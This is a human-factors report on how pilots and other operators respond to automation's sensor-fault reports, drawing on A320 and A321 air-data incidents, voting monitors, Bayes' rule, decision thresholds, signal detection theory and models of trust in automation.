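# How human operators respond when automation reports on the reliability of its sensors

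## What does the automation report about its sensors, and what can the operator do with it?

Aircraft, cars, power plants and drones depend on sensors that sometimes give wrong readings. Most of them carry software that checks the sensors and warns a person when one looks doubtful, and that person has to decide whether to accept the warning. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this decision in experiments, and accident investigators have reconstructed it from flight recorders. In this report, the operator is the person responsible for supervising the system, such as a pilot, driver, ship's officer, drone operator or control-room worker. The monitor is the part of the automation that assesses whether a sensor is reliable. The sensor-status report is what the monitor passes to the operator, which may be a warning flag, a confidence level,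 a diagnosis in words, or nothing.

On 12 September 2015, an Airbus A320 was climbing out of Perth, Western Australia, through rain showers. At about 8,000 feet the autothrust, which sets engine power, disconnected, followed ten seconds later by the autopilot. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, water had collected in the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air to give the airspeed. Each of the aircraft's three airspeed systems was wrong at some point. The computers detected this and raised an alert, NAV ADR DISAGREE (an ADR, or air data reference, is the unit that turns probe measurements into airspeed and related values). But the message area holds only seven lines, and higher-priority engine alerts had filled it. The crew, who were flying by hand and talking to controllers, first mentioned the airspeed alert almost eight and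 a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The procedure for that alert required the crew to compare the three airspeeds. If the speeds differed, the problem was airspeed. If they matched, the problem was angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and there was a "risk of undue stall warning". The airspeeds had corrected themselves by the time the first officer read out "two-fifty, two-fifty, two-fifty", so the crew decided, with some doubt, that the problem was angle of attack, and expected false stall warnings from then on. About fifty minutes later, in a turn at 2,550 feet, the stall warning sounded for six seconds. The captain continued the turn and repeatedly called "disregard". Nothing was wrong with the angle-of-attack sensors, and the warning was real. The aircraft landed safely.

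Crews still face this kind of problem. In July 2026, a British Airways A320 approaching Heathrow had an air data failure and a stall warning, followed by a second stall warning at 3,000 feet with a "possible aggressive recovery", according to *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, a notice from the French investigation bureau, BEA. The German news report *AAIB untersucht Mayday-Notfall bei British Airways* (2026) quotes the British investigators, who have provisionally classed the event as a serious incident. They will have to establish whether the second warning was genuine.

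### Sensor, monitor, operator

On the Perth flight, the sensors gave wrong readings and the monitor correctly detected a disagreement, but the crew diagnosed the wrong fault from its alert. It would be unfair to blame only the crew, because the alert used one name for two different faults, and the procedure's test for telling them apart worked only while the fault lasted. The ATSB found that the alert and procedure could mislead a crew whenever the airspeeds disagreed only briefly. Airbus began work to raise the alert's priority and remove the line about undue stall warnings.

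The layers also have different evidence. A monitor has the signals its designers connected to it, while an operator has the monitor's output plus some independent evidence, such as the nose attitude, engine power, ground speed and rain on the windscreen. An operator who looks only at the monitor's output cannot catch its mistakes.

### How a monitor reaches its verdict

Airliners carry three of each air data sensor so that computers can compare their values. According to the ATSB, if one value differs from the other two on an A320, the flight control system discards it and uses the pair. If all three differ, the system cannot determine which is correct and switches to alternate law, a simpler mode with fewer automatic protections.

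The computers need a threshold to decide when a reading differs from the others. Under one common rule, they reject any reading further than a threshold *T* from the mean of all three. Suppose two sensors read *v* and one reads *v − d*. The mean is *v − d*/3, so the odd reading is 2*d*/3 away from it and the matching readings are each *d*/3 away. The computers reject the odd reading once *d* exceeds 1.5*T*, while the matching pair stays within the threshold until *d* reaches 3*T*.

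An invented aircraft has three airspeed sensors, A, B and C, and a monitor that rejects any sensor reading more than 10 knots from the mean of the three. In one run, the aircraft flies steadily at 250 knots while C drifts low. When C reads 238, it is 8 knots from the mean of 246, and the monitor keeps it. When C reads 234, it is 10.7 knots from the mean of about 244.7, and the monitor rejects it. In the other run, ice traps the pressure in A and B during level flight at 250 knots, so both still read 250 when the aircraft slows. C is healthy, and its reading falls with the airspeed.

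| Run | A | B | C | Actual speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C drifts | 250 | 250 | 234 | 250 | Reject C (correct) |
| A and B freeze | 250 | 250 | 234 | 234 | Reject C (wrong) |

The two runs produce the same three readings, so no voting rule could give the right verdict in both. After the vote rejects C, A and B agree perfectly, and the aircraft could slow to 160 knots without the vote producing another alert.

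This happened with angle of attack instead of airspeed on 5 November 2014, when two of an Airbus A321's three angle-of-attack sensors froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. Their recorded values were 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The German accident investigators, BFU (2015), describe a rule much like the invented one. The computers compare each value with the mean of all three, and as long as they have not rejected units 1 and 2, they calculate from those two alone. As the aircraft gained speed, the angle at which its stall protection activates fell below the frozen value. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down and kept pushing while he pulled back on the stick. The aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. This was an automation surprise, the field's term for automation acting against the operator's expectation.

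About a minute after the autopilot came off, the computers rejected unit 3, the healthy one. The crew later passed the fault message, "PH6 AOA3", to technicians on the ground. It named the third angle-of-attack sensor. The technicians suggested looking up the individual values and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The crew switched it off, nothing changed, and they switched it back on. After reviewing the values, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, the aircraft went into alternate law, and it flew normally again, about 55 minutes after the trouble began.

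Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause disables several sensors in the same way at once. If each of the three sensors fails independently on one flight in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three flights in a million. They will usually be wrong by different amounts, so the computers will detect the disagreement. If icing also freezes two sensors alike on one flight in a hundred thousand, that adds ten flights in a million, more than three times the independent figure, and the two frozen sensors will agree. Adding identical sensors does little to protect against common-cause failures.

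An A320 crashed near Perpignan in November 2008, killing all seven people aboard, after ice blocked its angle-of-attack sensors. The crew did not know about the blockage and lost control during low-speed checks, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, a page that quotes the official report, gives the two stuck values as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both plausible for cruise. In the Perth case, the faults also had a common cause, blocked drain holes in all three probes, but the water produced errors at different times, so the computers could detect a disagreement.

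The first remedy after the A321 incident was a procedure for the operator. An emergency directive in December 2014 required crews to learn how to switch off two of the three units. *AD 2015-0087* (2015), from the European regulator EASA, superseded that directive and addressed replacing the sensors.

A monitor can avoid the weakness of voting by comparing a sensor's reading with a predicted value instead of with readings from duplicate sensors. It subtracts the prediction from the reading and raises a flag if the difference, called the residual, is too large. In the frozen run, suppose a model using engine power and nose attitude predicts 236 knots. The residuals are 14 knots for A, 14 for B and minus 2 for C. With a 10-knot threshold, the monitor rejects A and B and keeps C, the healthy sensor. PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool, applies a related idea to power plant equipment.

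The red speed flag on an Airbus A330 comes from a very crude check of this kind. Airbus' *Unreliable airspeed at takeoff* explains that the flag appears when measured airspeed is below 30 knots while ground speed is above 50. An aircraft rolling at 50 knots should measure an airspeed of roughly 50 knots, and the 20-knot gap allows for a tailwind. Because this check does not compare the probes with one another, it works even when all three are blocked. In one take-off with protective covers on all three probes, the flag appeared on both pilots' displays at 50 knots of ground speed. At about 140 knots, though, air pressure getting past the covers produced a reading between 30 and 50 knots on at least one display. Because that reading was above the 30-knot limit, the flag was replaced by a number that was wrong by around 100 knots.

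Pilots can do the same comparison by hand. Barthe's *Unreliable Speed*, a 2007 article for Airbus crews, describes tables that give the nose attitude and engine thrust needed for safe flight at each weight, altitude and phase of flight. It also describes a backup speed scale that uses angle of attack instead of air pressure, so blocked pitot probes cannot corrupt it, although frozen angle-of-attack sensors presumably could. Every model depends on inputs from other sensors, and its predictions are off whenever it leaves something out, such as ice adding drag to the wing. A tight threshold for the mismatch between prediction and reading turns those errors into false alarms (reports of faults that do not exist), while a loose one produces misses (real faults that go unreported).

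Signal-quality checks test a single sensor for values that are physically impossible, jumps faster than the aircraft could change, signal dropouts and failed electronic self-tests. The A320's electronic systems all contain built-in test equipment for this. Such tests are easy to run and catch broken wires, but a pitot probe full of water can pass every electrical test. A more useful check for icing looks for a signal that has stopped moving. The two frozen sensors on the A321 held their values for about an hour and a half, which is strange for a vane in moving air. BFU received analyses in which airlines had searched recorded flights for such constant values. Doing that in flight is harder because a healthy sensor also barely moves in a smooth cruise, so the monitor has to wait before it can distinguish the two.

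A learned classifier uses a rule that a computer derives from examples instead of one written by hand. Engineers label recordings of healthy and faulty sensors and train a model to separate them. The model then turns recent readings into a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alert when the score passes a cut-off. A classifier may pick up combinations of noise, temperature and disagreement between sensors that nobody thought to write down. It is weakest on faults that rarely appear in the training data, such as two sensors freezing at the same angle. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance of a fault only if somebody has checked that the scores match outcomes.

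Real systems mix these methods, and one monitor can use another's output as its input. The A320's engine computers check their own pressure sensors against the air data and switch to a different control mode if they cannot verify those sensors' readings. Bad air data can therefore set off an engine alert, and at Perth, engine alerts hid the message about air data.

### What reaches the operator

A flag, such as the red speed flag, marks a reading as unusable without giving the cause. It only helps if someone looks at it. In July 2018, an A330 took off from Brisbane at night with covers on all three pitot probes. ATSB's *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off* records that the speed flags appeared early in the take-off, but the crew did not see or respond to them until the aircraft was too fast to stop safely. ATSB (2022) treated the lack of an audible alert as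 a safety issue, since other critical failures on the same aircraft trigger both visual and audible alerts.

The automation can also stop using a sensor without alerting the operator. This makes sense because pilots do not want an alarm for every fault the computers can handle. The A320, for example, logs some faults for maintenance staff only. But the operator may then not know that the system has lost its spare sensor. NAV ADR DISAGREE appears only when the computers have already found one unit faulty or rejected it and the remaining two disagree. Airbus's later analysis of the Perth flight found that the standby airspeed was already wrong during the take-off roll, about four minutes before the first alert in the air.

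With a confidence level, the automation reports how reliable its sensors are, not just whether they are reliable. In *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018) mounted a strip of 30 coloured lights in a driving simulator, with colours ranging from red for low reliability to green for high, and updated it every second. The strip is meant to let a driver who is busy with something else look up more often when the colour changes.

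A diagnosis in words names the faulty part or the kind of fault, as "PH6 AOA3" did. It saves the operator a lot of work when it is correct, but a wrong diagnosis can lead the operator to a specific mistake, such as switching off the only good sensor.

Finally, the automation may hand control to the operator. When an A320's autopilot disconnects, a red light flashes and a loud "cavalry charge" sounds, but the alert doesn't give a procedure or explain the cause. The pilot has to fly the aircraft and work out the cause at the same time. At Perth, the crew sensibly concentrated on flying first, and the evidence disappeared while they were flying the aircraft.

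An operator can also delay deciding whether to accept the report. Barthe gives a procedure for doubtful airspeed. If safety is at stake, the crew first set a memorised nose attitude and thrust, which keeps the aircraft safe whichever sensor is at fault. Then they level off and look for the faulty sensor. If they find it, they fly on the remaining units, and if they cannot, they fly by the tables. She warns them not to "instinctively reject" a suspect unit, because two or even all three can give the same wrong reading. The procedure gives the crew time to investigate, which a driver with only a car's length to spare does not have.

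### Four outcomes

Sooner or later the operator does act on the monitor's assessment or against it, and the assessment is either right or wrong.

| | Operator accepts the assessment | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor is right | Right acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Monitor is wrong | Over-reliance | Right override |

In the invented example, switching off sensor C is right acceptance if C has drifted, but over-reliance if A and B have frozen. In both cases the operator sees the same readings and the same report, and takes the same action. To tell the cases apart, the operator needs evidence from outside the vote and some idea of how likely such a report is to be true, which depends partly on how often sensors fail. The absence of an alert also counts as an assessment, so an operator who carries on with a faulty sensor because no alert has come is over-relying on the monitor.

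One event can fall into two cells when over-reliance on one report causes under-reliance on another. The Perth crew accepted a wrong diagnosis that came out of the alert procedure, and this led them to reject a correct stall warning.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the automation reports or leaving a task to it. The review uses the older terms misuse and disuse for what the table calls over-reliance and under-reliance.

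Reliance on automation that gives alerts takes two forms, which Meyer distinguished in 2004 in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting on an alert. The other form is refraining from action as long as no alert comes. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call this second form "reliance" in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, but that word also has the wider meaning, so "reliance on silence" is clearer. A driver may brake at every collision alert and still watch the road constantly, which is high compliance with low reliance on silence. Another may read messages until the car beeps and then ignore the beep, which is low compliance with high reliance on silence.

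Trust influences how operators use automation but does not determine it. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because it isn't worth the effort. High workload or doubt about their own skill can also change what operators do without changing their opinion of the automation.

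They also ask how well trust fits the automation. Calibrated trust matches what the automation can do, so it rises and falls with reliability. Trust has good resolution if large changes in capability produce large changes in trust, and it is specific if a person can trust one function and doubt another. The captain's trust at Perth seems to have lacked specificity. Soon after dismissing the stall warning, the captain attributed a windshear detection fault to the same run of spurious alerts. The ATSB thinks that alert was probably real as well.

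We therefore cannot tell from a trust questionnaire what an operator does. In the simulator study by Faltaous and colleagues, the car made the wrong decision in three of every ten encounters during two stretches of driving, one with the lights in the high range and the other with them in the low range. Ninety per cent of the twenty participants noticed no difference in the car's performance, yet they reported trusting it more when the lights were reddish. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and a small questionnaire study cannot explain it. Still, stated trust changed with the lights while the car's accuracy stayed at 70 per cent.

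Counting how often people follow the automation is not enough either. Suppose a monitor issues 100 reports and 90 are right. One operator accepts all 100 and makes the correct choice 90 times. Another accepts 82 of the right reports and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, which is also 90 correct choices. But the first operator accepts all ten wrong reports, while the second accepts only two. If accepting a wrong report can put an aircraft into a dive, this difference matters more than the number of correct choices.

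In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this argument for AI advice in general. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway, and neither attitude shows whether they can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis therefore want researchers to record whether each piece of advice was correct and what the person did with it. Out of 729 search results, they found only 22 studies that met their criteria, including an objective measure of appropriate reliance, and 20 of those used novices. Novices using AI advice differ from a trained crew responding to an alarm, but studies of such crews need the same kind of record: the state of the sensor, the monitor's report, the operator's action, and, separately, what the operator said about trust.

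## When should an operator believe a sensor-fault report?

An operator who receives a fault report needs to know how likely it is that the sensor has really failed. That likelihood depends on both the monitor's accuracy and the base rate, which is how often the sensor is faulty regardless of any report.

Take an invented monitor. At one check in 1,000 the sensor is faulty. The monitor catches 99 per cent of faults, and it gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of checks of a healthy sensor. Over 100,000 checks the counts come out like this:

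| | Sensor faulty | Sensor healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault report | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No report | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 fault reports, about 9 per cent, are true. The monitor is right in 99 of every 100 checks, but most of its fault reports are false because healthy sensors far outnumber faulty ones.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. In words, take the odds of a fault before the report and multiply them by how many times likelier the report is with a faulty sensor than with a healthy one. That multiplier is the likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 1 to 999 and the ratio is 99 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 99, so the new odds are 99 to 999, roughly 1 to 10. Written with probabilities, the rule is:

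P(fault | report) = P(report | fault) × P(fault) / [P(report | fault) × P(fault) + P(report | healthy) × P(healthy)]

= 0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Operators can easily mistake the 99 per cent for the chance that the report is true, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often put the figure at 80 per cent. One proposed remedy is to count whole cases, as in the table above.

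The invented figures do not make the monitor look unfairly bad. Parasuraman and Hancock made the same calculation for car collision warnings in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Their hypothetical system detects 99.23 per cent of impending collisions with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. One alarm in six is true if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and one in fifty if it is 1 in 10,000.

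### Adding a cross-check

A pilot who doubts an airspeed reading can compare it with the speed that the nose attitude and engine power should produce. Suppose this comparison shows a mismatch for 90 per cent of faulty sensors and 4.5 per cent of healthy ones, so that a mismatch is 20 times as likely when the sensor is faulty. Among the 1,098 fault reports, about 89 of the true ones and 45 of the false ones will show a mismatch, so a report backed by a mismatch has about a 66 per cent chance of being true. If the comparison shows no mismatch, the chance of a fault drops to about 1 per cent.

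The order of the evidence makes no difference. A pilot who notices the mismatch before getting the report should also end up at 66 per cent. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this path independence and includes it in the benchmark for a rational agent, which people often fail to meet.

All of this assumes that the cross-check is independent, meaning that a healthy sensor wrongly reported as faulty is no more likely to show a mismatch than any other healthy sensor. If the pilot instead "confirms" the report on a second display that takes its data from the same probe, whatever triggered the report appears there too, in all 1,098 cases. That result is equally likely whether the report is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a fault stays at 9 per cent, though the pilot will probably feel surer. The same thing happens in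 the frozen-sensor example, where A and B have iced up and the monitor rejects C. A pilot who sees that C's airspeed differs from the other two has only repeated the monitor's comparison.

Many real cross-checks are only partly independent of the fault report. Rough air, for example, might cause many of the false alarms and also disrupt the pilot's comparison. If 45 per cent of the sensors falsely reported as faulty show a mismatch, instead of 4.5 per cent, the ratio falls from 20 to 2, and a report with a mismatch is true only about 17 per cent of the time. An operator therefore needs to know what a backup instrument measures and where its data come from, as well as how accurate it is.

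### What silence is worth

The absence of a fault report is also evidence that a sensor is working. In the table, only one of the 98,902 checks without a report involved a faulty sensor, so the absence of a report lowers the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. For most purposes, that risk is low enough for an operator to stop worrying.

But the calculation holds only for faults that the monitor can detect. A monitor that works by voting, for example, cannot detect two sensors freezing at the same value. If this fault is also present at one check in 1,000, the monitor will report nothing at 99 per cent of the checks where it is present, the same rate as when every sensor is healthy. The absence of a report therefore leaves the chance of that fault at about 1 in 1,000.

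Usually some faults are detectable by the monitor and others are not. Suppose that faults of all kinds still occur at one check in 1,000, but the monitor cannot detect a tenth of them. In a million checks there are 900 detectable faults, of which it misses 9, and 100 undetectable ones, of which about 99 go unreported. When the monitor reports no fault, the chance that there is one is then around 1 in 9,000, about eleven times higher than in the first calculation, and eleven out of twelve unreported faults are undetectable ones. This matters if engineers measured the 99 per cent detection rate using only faults they knew how to simulate. An operator with time for extra checks would do best to look for faults the monitor cannot detect.

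### Acting on a report that is probably false

A 9 per cent chance of a fault may be a very good reason to act as if the sensor has failed, even though it is a poor reason to believe that it has.

Call the chance of a fault *p*. Acting is a waste if the sensor is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(needless action). Ignoring the report does harm if the sensor is faulty, so its expected cost is *p* × C(ignored fault). Acting is the cheaper choice when:

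*p* > C(needless action) / [C(needless action) + C(ignored fault)]

If ignoring a real fault is 50 times as harmful as acting needlessly, acting is justified when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A report with a 9 per cent chance of being true is well above this threshold, so an operator can rightly act on it while thinking it is probably false.

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to decide how likely a disease must be before a doctor treats it. *The threshold model revisited* gives their full version, in which each of the four combinations of treatment and disease has its own value. The two costs in the short formula are differences between those values. For example, C(ignored fault) is how much worse it is to ignore a real fault than to act on it. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*,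 applied the same kind of reasoning to whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

Often the operator can also check first. Here are the costs of three policies over the 1,098 fault reports, using the attitude-and-power comparison from above:

| Policy | Needless actions | Ignored faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every report | 0 | 99 | 4,950 |
| Act on every report | 999 | 0 | 999 |
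| Cross-check, then act only on a mismatch | 45 | 10 | 545 |

Checking first results in the smallest total loss if the time and distraction of the check add less than about 0.4 units of loss per report. If they add more, the operator should act without checking.

A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. Suppose another cross-check shows a mismatch for 60 per cent of faulty sensors and 3 per cent of healthy ones. A mismatch is again 20 times more likely with a faulty sensor than with a healthy one, but if there is no mismatch, the chance of a fault is still about 4 per cent, which is above the 2 per cent threshold. The operator would act whatever the result, so the check isn't worth making. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this by splitting the single threshold in two. The doctor does nothing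 below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. With the better of the two cross-checks, and if checking has no downside, a pilot should check when the chance of a fault is between about 0.1 per cent and 16 per cent.

How likely a fault must be before a crew acts on a report depends on the action. Setting the memorised nose attitude and thrust from Barthe's procedure does little harm if the airspeed reading was correct. Switching off an air data unit can do more harm, since it may be the only good one. If switching off a good unit does as much harm as keeping a bad one, the threshold is 50 per cent, so a crew should switch the unit off if the probability of a fault is 66 per cent but not if it is 9 per cent.

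Sometimes acting on a false report does more harm than ignoring a true one. A pilot who stops for an alert late in the take-off roll risks running off the end of the runway. AIN's *Should pilots rethink go no go decision* (2015) reports on a review of about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Pilots aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of those ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. Only 21 per cent of the 97 involved an engine failure. If a needless stop at high speed is four times as harmful as taking off with a bad sensor, the pilot should stop only when the report is more than 80 per cent likely to be true, and even a report with a mismatch behind it falls short of that. At 50 knots, with plenty of runway left, the same report may be reason enough to stop.

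An operator who acts on all 1,098 reports accepts 999 wrong ones, and by researchers' usual definition each of those counts as over-reliance, even though with these costs the policy is far better than ignoring the reports. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that measures based on outcomes can mislead because they leave out how little the person could know when deciding. That seems right for judging an individual. A high count of accepted wrong reports may be the monitor's fault or nobody's, but such counts are still useful for finding out how often an operator and a monitor go wrong together.

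### Sensitivity and bias

Two operators can accept the same number of wrong reports for different reasons. One may be unable to tell right reports from wrong ones, while the other can tell them apart quite well but tends to accept them anyway. Signal detection theory, a way of modelling decisions about noisy signals, separates the ability to tell reports apart from the tendency to accept them.

Suppose each report strikes the operator as more or less convincing, depending on the other instruments, the weather and so on. Right reports are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. The operator accepts every report above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, describes where the operator puts the cut-off. Both come from two observed rates, the share of right reports the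 operator accepts (*H*) and the share of wrong reports the operator accepts (*F*):

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the operator cannot tell right reports from wrong ones. The operator leans towards accepting reports when *c* is negative and towards rejecting them when it is positive.

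*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used this framework on more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice 34 per cent of the time and rejected wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, so *H* = 0.34 and *F* = 0.20. The formulas then give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, which means that people could barely tell good advice from bad and strongly favoured their own first answer. Because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time overall, this bias lowered their accuracy. None of them was supervising a machine, so the numbers may not apply in a cockpit.

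Suppose an operator with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1 accepts 84 per cent of right reports and 50 per cent of wrong ones. A warning to be more sceptical might reduce acceptance of wrong reports to 20 per cent, but if sensitivity stays the same, acceptance of right reports falls to 56 per cent. To reject more wrong reports without also rejecting more right ones, the operator needs better evidence or more skill in using it.

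The best cut-off depends on the base rate, the costs and the monitor's output. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) works this out for an operator who sees some evidence directly and has an aid that either gives an alert or stays silent. After an alert, the operator should need less evidence of their own to conclude that the sensor is faulty, and after silence they should need more. The size of the shift depends only on how good the aid is.

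Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much an operator and an aid can gain by working together. If each has a *d′* of 1 for detecting the fault, their best joint *d′* is about 1.3. If the operator's *d′* is still 1 but the aid's is 2, the best is about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. If the aid's is only 0.5, the best is about 1.08, and an operator who gives the aid too much weight can do worse than with no aid. Meyer and Kuchar admit that even these gains are probably too high, because they assumed that the operator and the aid have independent information.

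A monitor also has a cut-off, which its designers choose. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), note that designers typically set it low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The invented monitor's cut-off is too low. Its *d′* is about 4.65, so raising the cut-off until false alarms fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would lower the share of faults it catches from 99 to about 94 per cent. Nearly half of its reports would then be true, instead of one in eleven. If the operator acts on every report and never checks during silence, and each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and each miss as 50, the total loss over 100,000 checks drops from 1,049 units to about 395, despite the extra misses. That total leaves out any effect on the operator, who may stop responding to a monitor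 that is usually wrong. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of the neglect of automation to false alarms, which they blamed on designers ignoring the base rate when choosing the cut-off.

### When nobody knows the numbers

The arithmetic is easy once somebody supplies the rates. Operators seldom have them. In an experiment the researcher can arrange for the aid's displayed figure to match the true chance, as Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), did, but a pilot looking at an amber message has no such figure. The base rate makes a large difference:

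| Base rate | Chance of a fault after a report | After a report and a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 17% |

Deciding whether to act on a report requires a less precise estimate of the base rate than calculating the probability of a fault. With losses of 1 and 50, acting on the hypothetical monitor's report is right whenever the base rate is above roughly 1 in 5,000. The operator, or more realistically the person who writes the operator's procedure, only has to judge whether the sensor's base rate is above or below that threshold.

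Even that can be hard to learn from records. Parasuraman and Hancock took a crash rate from a study of traffic on a highway in Albuquerque, 173 for every million times the car in front stopped. At that base rate, about two in three warnings would be correct from a system with a hit rate of 99.99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. But they point out that drivers were braking and swerving throughout, so the data do not show how many collisions were about to happen. Sensor records probably have a similar gap. The airspeeds at Perth returned to normal in flight, and maintenance staff may find no trace of a fault that clears before landing.

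A false-alarm rate is also meaningless without its unit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. With a false-alarm limit of 1 per cent for each short window of sound, it gave 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. That estimate is rough, based on about six alarms in six minutes of audio, but drivers would not put up with a rate anywhere near that high. At 1 per cent per check, the invented monitor would give one false alarm per hundred flights if it checked a healthy sensor once a flight, and about 36 an hour if it made a separate check every second.

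The rates also change with conditions. In the earlier example of an aircraft with three airspeed sensors, each sensor fails alone on one flight in 1,000, and ice freezes two alike on one flight in 100,000. If the monitor rejects C, either C has failed, or A and B have frozen together and C is the good one. If ice is equally likely to freeze any of the three pairs, it freezes A and B on one flight in 300,000, so the chance that the monitor has rejected the wrong sensor is only about 1 in 300. But if all of the freezing happens on the 1 per cent of flights that go through severe icing, the chance on those flights is 1 in 4, with the same readings and the same message. A pilot who has just climbed through icing therefore has important information that a voting monitor may not take into account.

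The time available to check a report also matters. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, compares several collision alerts. An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and they should respond within 5 seconds. A car may warn its driver only a few seconds before impact. Inagaki imagines a driver going fast on a dark night when the car warns of an obstacle ahead. The driver sees nothing and has no way to check. A ten-second cross-check would take too long, so the driver has to decide based on the alert, a vague sense of how often such alerts are right, and the consequences of obeying or ignoring it. Slowing down on an empty road does little harm, so even a fairly unreliable alert is worth obeying. With a truck close behind, braking hard is riskier, and the alert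 would have to be more reliable to justify it.

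## What makes operators trust, over-rely on or ignore the automation?

Most operators have only a vague sense of how often a sensor-status report is right. They judge it by how the system has behaved before, what colleagues say about it and what they remember from training. Trust based on these impressions can be much higher or lower than the monitor's reliability warrants.

### Where trust comes from

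Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance (the automation's record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). A pilot who has seen a voting monitor correctly reject several bad sensors knows something about its performance. That record is little help when two sensors freeze together, because it probably contains no such case. A pilot who understands the process knows that the monitor rejects sensors that disagree with the majority, and can work out that the majority may be iced up.

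Lee and See conclude that trust in automation develops in no fixed sequence and that people base it on whatever information they have. On the first day, that information comes mostly from the manual. Muir proposed in 1987 that, roughly, people start from the system's record and develop a general faith in it later. But when Muir and Moray tested this in 1996, on people who had read a description of what the automation was for, faith came first, and judgements of its dependability and predictability followed.

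Hearsay can also substitute for experience. Lee and See cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowing. Lee and See also argue that people mostly feel trust rather than calculate it, and that the feeling affects their analysis more than the reverse.

### A rule for updating trust

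Much of the early evidence on how trust changes comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, describe operators who could run the plant by hand or leave it to automatic control while the experimenters introduced faults. According to Lee and See's summary of this line of work, trust dropped most sharply right after a fault, kept falling for a while, and recovered gradually once the fault had gone. A first-order equation, in which the influence of each event fades exponentially, describes this pattern well. A time-series model of this type accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation.

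A stripped-down version of such a rule is:

new trust = old trust + *a* × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *a* sets how fast trust changes. If trust starts at 0.5 and *a* is 0.2, trust after one success is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The middle column below continues this calculation. In the last column, *a* doubles to 0.4 for failures, because Muir and Moray found that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to dominate people's trust in it.

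| Event | Trust, equal weights | Trust, failures weighted double |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Success | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Success | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Success | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Success | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Failure | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Success | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Success | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Success | 0.83 | 0.74 |

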